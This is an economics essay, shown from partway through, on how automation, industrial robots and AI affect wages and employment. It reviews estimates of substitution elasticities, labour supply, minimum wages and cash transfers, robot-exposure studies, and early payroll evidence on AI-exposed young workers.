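With one machine per worker, raising the share of automated tasks from 30% to 50% lowers pay at every σ. With ten machines per worker, the same change raises pay by 68% if σ is 0.5 and by 23% if σ is one, but lowers it by 3% if σ is two. So automation doesn't always lower wages when capital is fixed. If machines are already plentiful at the tasks they can do, moving some of them to a bottleneck task can raise pay immediately.

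The bottom row is much the same in every column. When machines do about 91% of tasks, ten machines and one worker are spread evenly across all tasks, so output is 11 and the wage is one for any σ. Firms would gain nothing by automating further, since a person costs no more than a machine. Restrepo's result that compute and labour add up follows the same logic. Once firms can use machines for any task and have enough of them, σ no longer affects pay.

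### Estimating σ

In principle, economists can estimate σ from how firms respond to prices. If welders' pay rises by 10% relative to engineers' pay and firms employ 5% fewer welders for each engineer, the elasticity between the two is about 0.5. But a firm with a large order for welded parts may hire more welders and bid up their pay at the same time. Data from such firms would make substitution look weaker than it is.

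Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, addresses this problem using records that link Danish workers, firms and robots from 1995 to 2015. The model combines workers from different occupations with a CES formula like the one above. Productivity in each occupation can differ across firms, and the model uses the mix of workers each firm chooses to account for those differences. Robots can also change the productivity of each occupation, so when a firm buys robots and lays off welders, the model does not attribute the layoffs to welders' pay alone.

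Korinek and colleagues say their value of 0.5 comes from a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, and it traces back to Humlum's estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Two prominent models therefore rely on the same estimate from one small country, so their agreement is not independent support. Korinek and colleagues accept that estimates range from below one to above one, and cite a 2019 study of occupations by Burstein, Morales and Vogel as an example of the wider literature.

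Substitution between occupations can also differ from substitution between tasks. When welders become expensive, a firm can give some of their work to other staff, which makes occupations look like closer substitutes than the tasks themselves. But a broad group contains many tasks that might easily replace one another, and an estimate of substitution between groups misses this. The true σ could therefore be above or below 0.5.

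### What capital-labour estimates can reveal

Jones and Tonetti put an upper limit on σ indirectly, using many economists' estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. As in Restrepo's model, this elasticity is at least as high as σ, because firms also hand borderline tasks to machines when wages rise.

That extra response can be large. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 10%. If firms don't change which tasks machines do, the number of machines per worker rises by about 5%. If they automate one more task in every hundred, it rises by about 9%. An economist who knew only the totals would then estimate an elasticity of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

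Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues (2022), who survey past estimates and argue for an average of 0.3, Young (2025), who finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find 0.5 to 0.7. If these estimates are upper limits, then σ is below 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which one is right. Jones and Tonetti's own choice of 0.3 equals the lowest of these limits. The limits don't show how far below them σ might be.

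Some economists find an elasticity above one, which would place almost no restriction on σ. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to one assumption. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), who find a value above one, assume that technology does not change in step with the price of machines, while Oberfield and Raval do not make this assumption. It is doubtful because machines often become cheaper and more capable at the same time. For example, if machines become 10% cheaper and firms use 12% more of them per worker, the elasticity appears to be 1.2. But if half of that increase came from inventions that let machines do new tasks, the elasticity due to price alone would be only 0.6.

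The evidence favours a σ below one for the economy of recent decades. Most estimates of substitution between capital and labour are below one, and the share of income going to owners of computers has fallen, which is consistent with tasks being complements. There is much less support for a specific value such as 0.3 or 0.5.

### Why past values may not hold for AI

Capital in these studies includes office buildings, trucks and furniture, few of which can do a person's job. Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, studies robots separately by matching the prices of imported robots with the tasks of different occupations. A 10% fall in the cost of using robots lowers wages in American production and transport occupations by 1.2%. The estimated elasticity of substitution between robots and production workers is higher than the one for capital goods in general. Berg and colleagues lacked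 a direct estimate of this kind. But it measures how easily a robot replaces a worker within an occupation, so it can be high even if σ across tasks is low.

AI also divides work along different lines from industrial robots, so a study of welders and engineers is weak evidence of how much extra legal analysis could make up for a shortage of nurses. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 even within a task. Their model treats contract review by AI and by a lawyer as different products, and customers are slow to switch when one becomes cheaper. Humlum's comparison of broad occupations provides no evidence for this assumption. If the two kinds of review are nearly interchangeable, cheap AI would draw customers away from lawyers much faster than the model predicts.

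A constant σ is a simplifying assumption. Past estimates of σ come from fairly small changes in prices, whereas AI could make some kinds of work thousands of times more plentiful. Firms will probably make the easiest substitutions first. A builder with unlimited software can replace some site visits with better plans and simulations, but somebody still has to lay the pipes. The tasks might therefore look like substitutes at first and complements later, which would lower the output ceiling and raise the value of the remaining human work.

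The capital-labour elasticity can change too. Martinez (2019), in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares*, builds a model in which this elasticity depends on how far automation has advanced and how unevenly it has spread among firms. Economists may therefore infer a tighter or looser upper limit for σ from one period than from the next, even if σ stays the same.

The value of σ may also influence which tasks machines learn. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, machines learn from the data that work produces, and full automation follows if σ is below 1/η, where η measures how strongly more data raises a machine's productivity. If η is one-half, for example, the threshold is two, so even tasks that are moderate substitutes could be fully automated. In that case, an economist who had estimated σ accurately from past data would still forecast wages incorrectly if they assumed that the tasks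 people do today will always need people.

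## From wages to the employment rate: labour supply and wage floors

Many models of automation predict wages but not how many people will have a job. Berg and colleagues, for example, assume that labour supply is "perfectly inelastic", so everyone keeps working whatever the pay. To forecast the employment rate with such a model, an economist has to add an assumption about how many people stop working when pay falls, or about how far pay can fall.

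### One wave of robots, five employment rates

In the additive economy, robots are simply extra workers. Suppose that α is one-third, other capital is fixed and 60 of every 100 adults have a job. Then 60 robots arrive. If H people still work, the wage is:

new wage ÷ old wage = [60 ÷ (H + 60)]^(1/3)

The outcome depends on the labour market:

| Assumption | Wage | Employment rate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
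| Everyone keeps working at any wage | −21% | 60% | +59% |
| Labour-supply elasticity of 0.25 | −20% | 57% | +56% |
| Labour-supply elasticity of 1 | −18% | 49% | +49% |
| Pay can fall by 10% at most | −10% | 22% | +23% |
| Pay cannot fall | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second and third rows, the number of people who want to work is 60 × (new wage ÷ old wage)^elasticity. With an elasticity of one, employment falls by the same percentage as pay. If pay fell by 21%, 21% of workers would leave, but those remaining would each have more capital, which would raise pay again. Pay and employment therefore both settle 18% lower.

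In the last two rows, people want jobs that firms won't offer. At 90% of the old wage, firms want about 82 workers (60 ÷ 0.9³), human or robot. Robots fill 60 of those places, because their owners have already paid for them and will accept a lower rent to keep them busy. That leaves 22 places for people. If pay cannot fall at all, firms want only 60 workers, and robots fill every place. Output doesn't rise, because each robot has replaced a person.

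Job losses also depend on the number of robots. If pay can fall by 10%, the first 22 robots eliminate no jobs, but each one after that eliminates exactly one. If pay cannot fall, every robot eliminates one job. More capital of other kinds, such as new factories, would reverse the losses. To bring all 60 people back to work, this other capital would have to grow by 46% in the fourth row and double in the last.

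### How many people stop working when pay falls

Economists often estimate the labour-supply elasticity from events that briefly change take-home pay, such as a year without income tax. In *Does Indivisible Labor Explain the Difference Between Micro and Macro Elasticities?*, Chetty, Guren and colleagues combine such studies and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for the decision whether to work, which is the value in the second row of the table.

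The true figure may be lower. *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply* (Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues, 2024) collects 762 estimates from 38 studies, which average about 0.5. Researchers who find a negative elasticity tend to suspect a mistake and leave it out, because it makes no sense in theory, while estimates that are too high by the same margin look plausible and get published. This pushes the average up. After correcting for this bias and giving more weight to studies of policy changes, Elminejad and colleagues describe the remaining elasticity as "tiny". It is larger for women and for people close to retirement.

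These estimates concern temporary changes in pay, whereas automation could lower pay permanently. In standard theory, people reduce their work less after a permanent pay cut than after a temporary one, because they cannot wait for better pay to return. A permanent cut also makes them poorer, which gives them a reason to keep working.

A more serious problem is that tax holidays raise take-home pay, while the models predict a fall. Mui and Schoefer (2021), in *Reservation Raises*, asked representative samples of Americans and Germans how large a change in pay would make them switch between working and not working for one month. Their answers imply that a 10% rise would increase employment in Germany by only about 4%, because most people outside the labour force would need a much larger rise to take a job. Employment would fall by about 12% if pay were cut by 10%, and by even more in the United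 States.

With the German elasticity of about 1.2 for pay cuts, the employment rate in the additive economy would fall to 47%. But the survey asked about a pay cut lasting only one month. Many people would take an unpaid month off rather than work for 10% less, but far fewer could afford to stop working for years. The survey therefore gives good reason to doubt that one elasticity fits both pay rises and cuts, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a permanent cut. For a permanent cut of about 20%, the evidence best fits the first two rows of the table, where the employment rate is between 57% and 60%.

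Elminejad and colleagues caution that even if the average person barely responds, total employment can drop sharply if many people are close to the point where work stops being worthwhile.

### Minimum wages

The last two rows of the table assume that something stops wages from falling. Slow wage adjustment can do this for a few years, and a legal minimum wage can do it for much longer.

When a minimum wage raises a group's pay, economists measure the effect on jobs with the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in the group's employment divided by the percentage change in its pay. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, report a median of −0.13 across 72 published studies. At that median, a minimum wage that raises a group's pay by 10% reduces its employment by about 1.3%.

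*A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* (Dube) compares American states that raised their minimum wage after 2013 with states that kept the federal one. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown by 7.7% more in the states that raised it, while the difference in employment growth was 0.3%, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.3 points.

In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) dispute the claim that newer statistical methods have shown that minimum wages eliminate few jobs. Estimates can vary greatly with the method. For restaurants, one approach gives an own-wage elasticity of −0.03 and another gives −0.52, although both estimates are imprecise.

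Even an own-wage elasticity of −0.52 implies a much weaker response than in the additive economy, where firms cut total labour by 3% when pay rises 1% above the market level. If half of that labour is robots that keep running, the whole cut falls on people, who lose 6% of their jobs. If pay can fall by at most 10%, the wage stays 13% above the level it would otherwise reach. This would lower the employment rate from 60% to 59% with an elasticity of −0.13 and to 56% with −0.52, compared with 22% in the model.

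The gap arises partly because past minimum wages applied to a minority of workers, whose employers could raise prices and had no machine that could do the whole job. Some employers may also have been paying workers less than their output was worth, so they could afford to pay more. These factors would do little to protect jobs if robots could do every job and the minimum applied to most of the workforce. The studies are therefore good evidence that a modest wage floor eliminates few jobs today, but weak evidence about the effect of a high one in an economy where many machines are close substitutes for people.

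A wage floor can also increase the number of robots, which the table holds fixed. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses data on American factories from 1992 to 2021 and compares similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10% higher minimum wage makes a factory about 8% more likely to adopt robots, so if 5% of factories would otherwise have adopted them, 5.4% do. Fortune (2026) reports a similar pattern in Germany after the country introduced a minimum wage in 2015. The factories most likely to respond with robots had many workers in simple, routine manual jobs. Fortune also points out that the American study does not follow displaced workers, so it cannot show how many found other jobs.

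### Benefits as a floor

Unemployment benefits create a less rigid floor. Mui and Schoefer explain that the lowest pay a person will accept depends on what she gives up by working, including her free time and any benefits that stop when she takes a job. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day, would receive $40 in benefits if she didn't work, and values her free time at $20. She will work as long as the job pays more than $60 a day.

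If everyone were like her, the 60 robots would not change the employment rate, because they lower pay only to $79. Pay would fall to $60 only if there were 3.6 robots for each worker, and each robot added after that would put one person out of work.

But the employment rate falls if the government ties benefits to national income and pays for them by taxing the robots' owners. With everyone at work, the robots raise output by 59%, so the benefit rises to about $63. The benefit and free time are then worth $83 together, more than the new wage of $79. Some people stop working, which raises pay and lowers output, until the employment rate settles at about 53%. The same robots can therefore have no effect on the employment rate or lower it by seven percentage points, depending on whether benefits rise with national income.

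### When people can afford to work less

People may also work less because they have become richer, like the machine-owning household in Growiec's model. Economists call this the income effect.

Lottery wins are a clean test of how unearned income affects work, because luck determines who gets the money. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) finds that each extra dollar of unearned income lowers a household's earnings from work by about 50 cents.

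Suppose every worker in the additive economy owns one robot. The robot brings in as much as a person earns, so on this estimate people would give up half of their earnings. If they did this only by leaving their jobs, the employment rate would fall from 60% to 30%. Pay would be 13% below its old level, a smaller drop than if everyone had kept working. Where a worker used to earn $100,000, a worker and their robot would now bring in an average of $131,000 between them. In practice, many people would cut their hours or move to an easier job instead, so the employment rate would fall less.

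Cash experiments suggest a weaker response. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and other income by about $1,800 a year, or 16 cents for each extra dollar. With that response, employment in the additive economy would fall to about 51%.

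The estimate has changed since the first version of the study, which put the drop in participation at 2.0 percentage points and found that partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. OpenResearch, which ran the experiment, summarises that version in *NBER Working Paper*. According to its *Key Findings*, recipients under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to have a job, but there was no statistically significant effect among older recipients. The payments were due to end after three years, so giving up a career would have been risky. A permanent income from machines might have a larger effect.

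By contrast, the American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reviews 30 randomised American pilots and finds that cash payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. However, only four of the pilots paid the basic income to 500 people or more, and results from small trials vary a lot by chance. The lottery study and the large cash experiment, which found that unearned income reduces work, are stronger evidence.

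If only 5% of adults owned robots and all those owners stopped working, this would directly lower the employment rate by at most five percentage points.

### Chosen and forced falls in employment

The employment rate does not distinguish between a chosen fall in employment, in which people could get a job at the going wage but prefer not to take it, and a forced fall, in which people would take such a job but cannot get one.

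Employment can fall for both reasons at once. Suppose pay can fall by 10% at most and the labour-supply elasticity is 0.25. At the lower wage, about 58 of every 100 adults still want a job, but only 22 have one. The employment rate has fallen by 38 points, of which less than two come from people who no longer want a job at that wage and 36 from people who want one but can't get it. The unemployment rate would be 62% if everyone in the second group kept looking for work, but it could be close to zero if they gave up.

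A fall in employment can be bad for workers even when they choose to stop working. When the labour supply elasticity is one and the employment rate drops to 49%, nobody is involuntarily out of work, but people leave because their pay has fallen by 18%. They are worse off unless they have gained some other income. A worker who cuts back because she owns a robot also chooses to work less, but she does so because she is richer.

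The distinction also affects the estimates. Elminejad and colleagues point out that employment rises in a boom partly because firms offer more jobs, and that people in a slump lose jobs they wanted to keep. Studies that compare national employment with national wages can misclassify these changes as workers' choices, which makes the labour-supply elasticity look too high. An economist who uses this overestimate in a model of automation will then describe forced job losses as voluntary.

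### When robots take the first job on the ladder

In the models so far, people decide whether to work based on current pay. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) assumes instead that they consider pay over their whole career, and finds that automation can then lead some of them to leave the labour force and can even reduce the country's output.

A career in the model has two halves of 20 years each. Workers do junior tasks in the first half, which gives them the experience they need for better-paid senior tasks in the second. People can instead stay outside the labour force and work at home, where experience brings no reward. When robots take over junior tasks, junior pay falls, but senior pay rises because senior staff have cheaper help. If the robots save firms very little money, the two changes are equal in size.

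Suppose juniors earn $40,000 a year and seniors $75,600, and robots then lower junior pay by $1,000 a year and raise senior pay by the same amount. Total pay over the career is unchanged, but people value a dollar less the later they receive it. At the 10% annual interest rate that Asriyan and colleagues use, a dollar received 20 years from now is worth only 15 cents today. Each $1,000 lost in the first half of the career and regained 20 years later therefore lowers the career's value by about $850, and some people no longer choose it.

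The economy loses output when they leave. Before the change, a person who was just willing to start this career would have valued a year of work at home at about $44,600. Over a full career she would have produced an average of $57,800 a year, so the country loses about $13,200 a year. Output rises at first, because experienced workers benefit from the robots, and falls only when too few juniors have followed them. If robots took over senior tasks instead, the effect would reverse, because pay would shift towards the start of the career.

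Larger cost savings can outweigh this loss. Asriyan and colleagues match the model to the American economy of 1980 and estimate that robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones. If robots cut the cost of those tasks by 30%, output including work at home rises by 2.6% in the long run. It would have risen by about 3.5% if people had chosen the career with the highest average pay, regardless of when the pay arrived. Participation falls by 4.5 percentage points, and GDP, which leaves out work at home, rises by only about half a percent.

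The share of American men aged 20 to 59 outside the labour force rose from 10.4% in 1980 to 15.0% in 2019, almost exactly as much as the model predicts. This close match is a reason for caution, because Asriyan and colleagues accept that other causes are likely, yet the model leaves almost none of the rise for them to explain.

Two of the model's inputs make the effect large. The first is a labour-supply elasticity of 0.75, which equals the sum of two estimates by Chetty and colleagues for temporary pay changes, 0.5 for hours and 0.25 for the decision to work. But people in the model can choose only whether to work, and with an elasticity of 0.25, participation would fall by roughly 1.5 percentage points instead of 4.5. The second input is an interest rate of 10%, based on the cost of personal loans. At 3%, moving $1,000 to the second half of the career would cost a young worker about $450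 a year instead of $850.

Some evidence supports this mechanism. Asriyan and colleagues compare American industries with the same overall exposure to robots but a different balance between junior and senior tasks. Employment fell by about 10% more after 1980 where the bias towards junior tasks was one standard deviation stronger. The workforce in those industries also grew older, and pay rose faster with experience, as the model predicts. But a young person who avoids one industry may take a job in another, so these comparisons cannot show how many people left the labour force.

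## What industrial robots did to employment

Comparing places instead of industries solves part of that problem, because a person who cannot get a job at the car plant usually looks for other work nearby. Most of the evidence on robots and the employment rate therefore comes from local labour markets. This evidence covers industrial robots, which the International Federation of Robotics (2026), an industry association, defines as automatically controlled, reprogrammable machines with more than one use. The definition includes robot arms that weld, paint, assemble or pack, but excludes looms, cranes and lifts because they have a single purpose or need an operator.

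### Comparing places by their exposure to robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compare 722 American commuting zones, which are areas that approximate local labour markets. Nobody has counted the robots in each zone, so they estimate a zone's exposure from the industries it had before robots spread:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

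Suppose the car industry adds 30 robots per thousand car workers and no other industry adds any. A zone with 20% of its workers in car plants then has an exposure of 6 robots per thousand workers, and a zone with 2% has an exposure of 0.6. The actual measure covers 19 industries and subtracts the robots each industry would have added just because its output grew. Between 1993 and 2007, exposure rose by less than one robot per thousand workers in many parts of the country, but by five to ten in parts of Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes.

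A simple comparison of exposure and jobs could mislead because a recession in Detroit, for example, might lead car makers both to cut jobs and to change their plans for robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore use only the part of American exposure that they can predict from robot adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, largely because their populations were ageing faster, and a recession in Detroit would not drive their manufacturers' decisions to buy robots.

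The method would still fail if something else, most obviously competition from China, hurt the same industries on both continents. But within manufacturing, the industries that adopted the most robots tended to face less Chinese competition. Zones with high exposure to robots also followed similar trends to other zones between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

From 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points (give or take about 0.18) and its hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand adults, and a drop of 0.39 points is 3.9 fewer jobs per thousand adults, so each robot eliminated about six local jobs. Fewer than half of these were in manufacturing. The rest were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost jobs because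 local people had less to spend.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the data to 2014, the employment loss shrinks to 0.25 percentage points but the wage loss grows to 1.1%. They suggest that wages kept adjusting and some of the jobs came back, as predicted by models in which wages adjust slowly.

### From local losses to a national figure

The local estimate compares places, so it misses the effects robots have on the whole country. When a plant in Michigan installs robots, people in Oregon pay less for cars and spend the savings on other things, and shareholders in every state receive part of the profit. Comparing Michigan with Oregon cannot show how large these gains are.

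Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate the national effects with a model in which commuting zones sell goods to one another but provide services only to their own residents. They take several inputs from other research: robots cut the cost of a task by 30%, each robot does the work of three people, and a quarter of spending goes on goods that zones trade. They set the remaining two, the responses of labour supply and robot supply, so that the model reproduces the local losses of 0.39 points in the employment rate and 0.77% in wages. They then calculate what happens when robots spread in all zones and the zones share the gains.

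*Robots and Jobs* estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs for the robots that American firms added between 1993 and 2007. The 2017 working-paper version put the fall in the employment rate at 0.18 to 0.34 points, and the data up to 2014 imply a fall of 0.15 points.

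Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figure than about the local one. The labour-supply elasticity is a particularly doubtful input. The model matches the local estimates only if this elasticity is about six, whereas the studies of individual decisions to work discussed in the previous section suggest 0.25 or less. Acemoglu and Restrepo defend the high value because it fits short-run swings in national employment. But those swings include forced job losses, so a value of six may instead reflect wages that were slow to fall.

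### Germany, France and other countries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compare industries in 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007. According to Restrepo, moving from no robots to the car industry's level of robot use roughly doubles or triples an industry's output per worker and raises average wages by about 10%. Employment in the industry falls by an estimated 20% to 40%, roughly, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Graetz and Michaels find no effect on total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declines.

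Dauth and colleagues (2021) apply the local method to Germany, which has far more robots per worker than the United States. Each robot eliminates about two manufacturing jobs in a region, close to the American figure of two to three. Yet total employment in the region does not fall, because business services expand and take on young people who would once have started their careers in factories. Restrepo suggests that German regions kept more of the gains, perhaps because companies that build and install robots grew there. The main difference between the two countries is therefore outside the factories, where services shrank along with local incomes in exposed American zones but grew in Germany.

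Total employment can stay stable even when the people whose work disappears suffer large losses. Restrepo describes how US cities replaced human telephone operators with mechanical exchanges between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Existing operators became eight percentage points less likely to have a job later on, but women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to work as before.

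*The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) collects results from other countries. Chiacchio and colleagues find that each robot displaces three to four workers in six European countries, while Klenert and colleagues find that robots and total employment rose together in 14 European countries. For France, Aghion and colleagues estimate a loss of ten jobs per robot, which is larger than the American estimate but depends heavily on the controls used. Without controls, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the local employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. When they control for the share of manufacturing in each area, the effect becomes much smaller and statistically insignificant, but with some other combinations of controls it is large and significant again.

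French areas with many robots also have many factories, and factories were losing jobs for several reasons, so it is hard to isolate the effect of robots. Every study of this type has the same problem. Aghion and colleagues add that the exposure measure assumes an industry uses the same number of robots per worker everywhere, and that more than a third of robots are in the car industry, so measured exposure largely follows the location of car plants.

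Acemoglu and Restrepo's result survives when they leave out the car industry, and the estimated loss gets somewhat larger when they drop the ten most exposed zones, including Detroit. Zones with high exposure also have more companies that install robots, which suggests that the measure tracks actual robot use. But the data cover only 13 manufacturing industries, too few to separate the effect of robots from the effects of other differences between industries. Asriyan and colleagues' 2026 comparison of junior and senior tasks also relies on differences between industries, so it has the same problem.

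### Firms that hire while their rivals shrink

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the local results. Restrepo reports that French manufacturers that adopted robots between 2011 and 2014 increased value added by 20% and employment by 10%. In Spain, adopters' sales rose by 25% and employment by 10%, and in Humlum's Danish data, they rose by 20% and 10%. Sales or value added grew faster than employment in all three countries, so workers' share of the firm's income fell. In Denmark, the share of pay going to production workers such as welders and assemblers fell by a fifth.

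Some of the growth at firms that adopt robots may have begun before they bought them, since firms often buy robots when they are already expanding or when demand is strong. Adopters may also grow at the expense of other firms. In both France and Spain, firms whose competitors adopted robots lost sales and jobs.

Existing staff do not necessarily benefit when a firm that automates grows. Bessen and colleagues find that workers in the Netherlands whose employer invests heavily in automation are more likely to leave the firm and, over five years, lose income equal to about 10% of one year's pay.

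Aghion and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from French data on factory machinery of all kinds. Employment rises both in the firms that automate and in their industries as a whole, because French producers win customers from foreign ones. Restrepo replies that the study mostly captures firms that buy more or better machines for work that machines already did. He points out that labour's share of income in these firms did not fall, although it should fall when machines take over people's tasks. This is a reasonable objection to using the result as evidence about robots. However, even if Aghion and colleagues are right about France, their result does not show that automation would raise employment everywhere, because France gained jobs by taking customers from other countries.

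### One investment at four levels

An invented example shows how all these results can be true together. Two plants in the same town each employ 100 people and sell 100 units. One installs robots and now needs 0.7 workers per unit. It cuts its price, sells 160 units and employs 112 people. The other plant's sales drop to 50 units, and it keeps 50 workers. The town's shops and builders lose customers and dismiss 22 people. In the rest of the country, buyers spend the money they save from the lower price, which creates 30 jobs.

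| Where an economist looks | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| The plant with robots | +12 |
| Both plants | −38 |
| The whole town | −60 |
| The whole country | −30 |

A study of firms would find that the adopter grew by 12% while its rival halved, and a study of towns would find a loss twice as large as the national one. If a software company in the town had hired 60 people because robot users needed its services, the town would have had fewer factory jobs but no change in total employment, as in German regions. If buyers' savings had created 70 jobs elsewhere instead of 30, the country would have gained 10 jobs while the town lost 60.

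The first three rows can come from data. The last row needs an estimate of the jobs created elsewhere, which economists have so far obtained mostly from models. The 0.2-point figure is therefore less well supported than the 0.39-point one, even though it is more important.

### How the simple models compare

The national estimate can be used to check the models from earlier sections. If a robot does the work of three people, one more robot per thousand workers is equivalent to a 0.3% larger workforce. The table shows the models' predictions, assuming that other capital is fixed, α is one-third and 60% of adults have a job. The task model also assumes that σ is one and robots save 30%.

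| | Wage | Employment rate | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate | −0.42% | −0.2 points | −0.75% |
| Additive model, labour-supply elasticity of 0.25 | −0.09% | −0.01 points | −0.1% |
| Additive model, pay cannot fall | 0% | −0.18 points | −0.3% |
| Task model, everyone keeps a job | −0.25% | 0 points | −0.25% |

The additive model with rigid pay predicts a job loss close to the estimate, because it assumes that each robot replaces three people and that none of them finds other work. But it predicts no fall in wages, while the estimated fall is substantial. All three versions predict less than half of the estimated loss of labour income.

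Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model produces a larger loss partly because it combines tasks in fixed proportions, so σ is zero. It also assumes that the specialist companies that install robots are in short supply, so they charge more when demand for robots rises, and less of the saving reaches customers as lower prices. Both assumptions are plausible for the 1990s. Alternatively, the estimate may be too high because it still includes some of the general decline of manufacturing, as the French results suggest. The available studies do not settle which explanation is right.

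### From two robots per thousand workers to a hundred

The world's factories had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 during the year, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation measures density as robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees:

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
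| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| United States (2024) | 307 |
| World | 152 |

The American figure is from the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, and the others are from November 2026. These numbers look high because they leave out everyone who works outside a factory. The United States had 393,700 industrial robots in 2024, according to the federation's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). In a workforce of 164 million, that is only 2.4 robots per thousand workers, about one more per thousand than in the late 2000s. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, the increase since then would have lowered it by about 0.2 points, which is less than the sampling error in a single month's figure.

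The number of robots has also grown more slowly than some forecasters expected. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their estimate to two scenarios that the Boston Consulting Group published in 2015. In the faster one, American firms would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers by 2025, which would lower the employment rate by one percentage point. In the slower one, they would add about three per thousand, which would lower it by 0.6 points. The country's total stock in 2024 was smaller than the increase in either scenario. Installations rose by 11% to 38,000 in 2025, and more than a third of the new robots went to car makers, according to *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), also from the federation.

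If the United States had 100 more robots for every thousand workers, multiplying by 0.2 would give a fall in the employment rate of 20 percentage points, from 59.3% to 39.3%. Adding that many robots would require about 16 million, more than three times as many as there are in the world today.

Scaling up the measured effect of a robot does not give a valid forecast. If each robot always eliminated the same number of jobs, the employment rate would reach zero at about 300 robots per thousand workers and become negative after that. The effect of an extra robot must therefore change at some point, but the data cannot show where, because they come from places that added at most about ten robots per thousand workers, and usually about one. In the additive model, 100 robots per thousand workers, each doing the work of three people, reduce the employment rate by about one percentage point if the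 labour-supply elasticity is 0.25 and by 18 points if pay cannot fall. Multiplying Germany's result for total employment by 100 gives no fall at all.

The robots in these studies also worked almost entirely in manufacturing, and mostly in a few industries. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the sector that uses robots employs only 18% of workers. Someone who lost a factory job could look for work in the sectors that employed the other 82%, where there were hardly any robots. If robots spread through warehouses, shops, hospitals and building sites at the same time, displaced workers would have fewer such jobs to move to, and each robot could reduce employment more than in the past.

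On the other hand, prices would fall for many more products, owners could spend several decades building more of the other capital that people and robots both use, and new kinds of work would have longer to appear. These effects could reduce the loss per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that some of them might emerge only slowly and that the response could change once robots are widespread.

The machines would also be different. An industrial robot repeats a few movements in a place that engineers have arranged around it, and setting it up often costs more than the robot itself. A general-purpose robot that could learn a new job in an afternoon would be cheaper to install, so firms could save much more than 30% and pass more of the saving on to customers. But it could also do the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. A welder replaced by a robot in 1995 could still learn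 to drive a truck or fit kitchens, and the estimate of 0.2 points comes from a period when no robot could do either.

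## What the data on AI and the experts' forecasts show so far

Industrial robots did not affect most office jobs, whereas people use AI systems such as ChatGPT mainly for office work. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of data. They have found no clear effect of AI on total employment in the United States. However, firms have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

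### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, a rating of how much a language model could take over or speed up their tasks, and divide them into fifths.

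| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had also grown by 10%. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers have no comparable gap.

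Firms have been hiring fewer of these young people, not dismissing more of them. Base pay has changed little, even for new recruits, though the data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares. This fits models in which wages adjust slowly. It fits less well with the career model of Asriyan and colleagues, in which young people stay away because junior pay has dropped.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users mainly hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly work alongside it. This matches the distinction in task models between machines that replace people and tools that help them. But the data are weak evidence of how large the cost savings are, because a firm that saves 5% by automating junior work may cut hiring as much as one that saves 50%.

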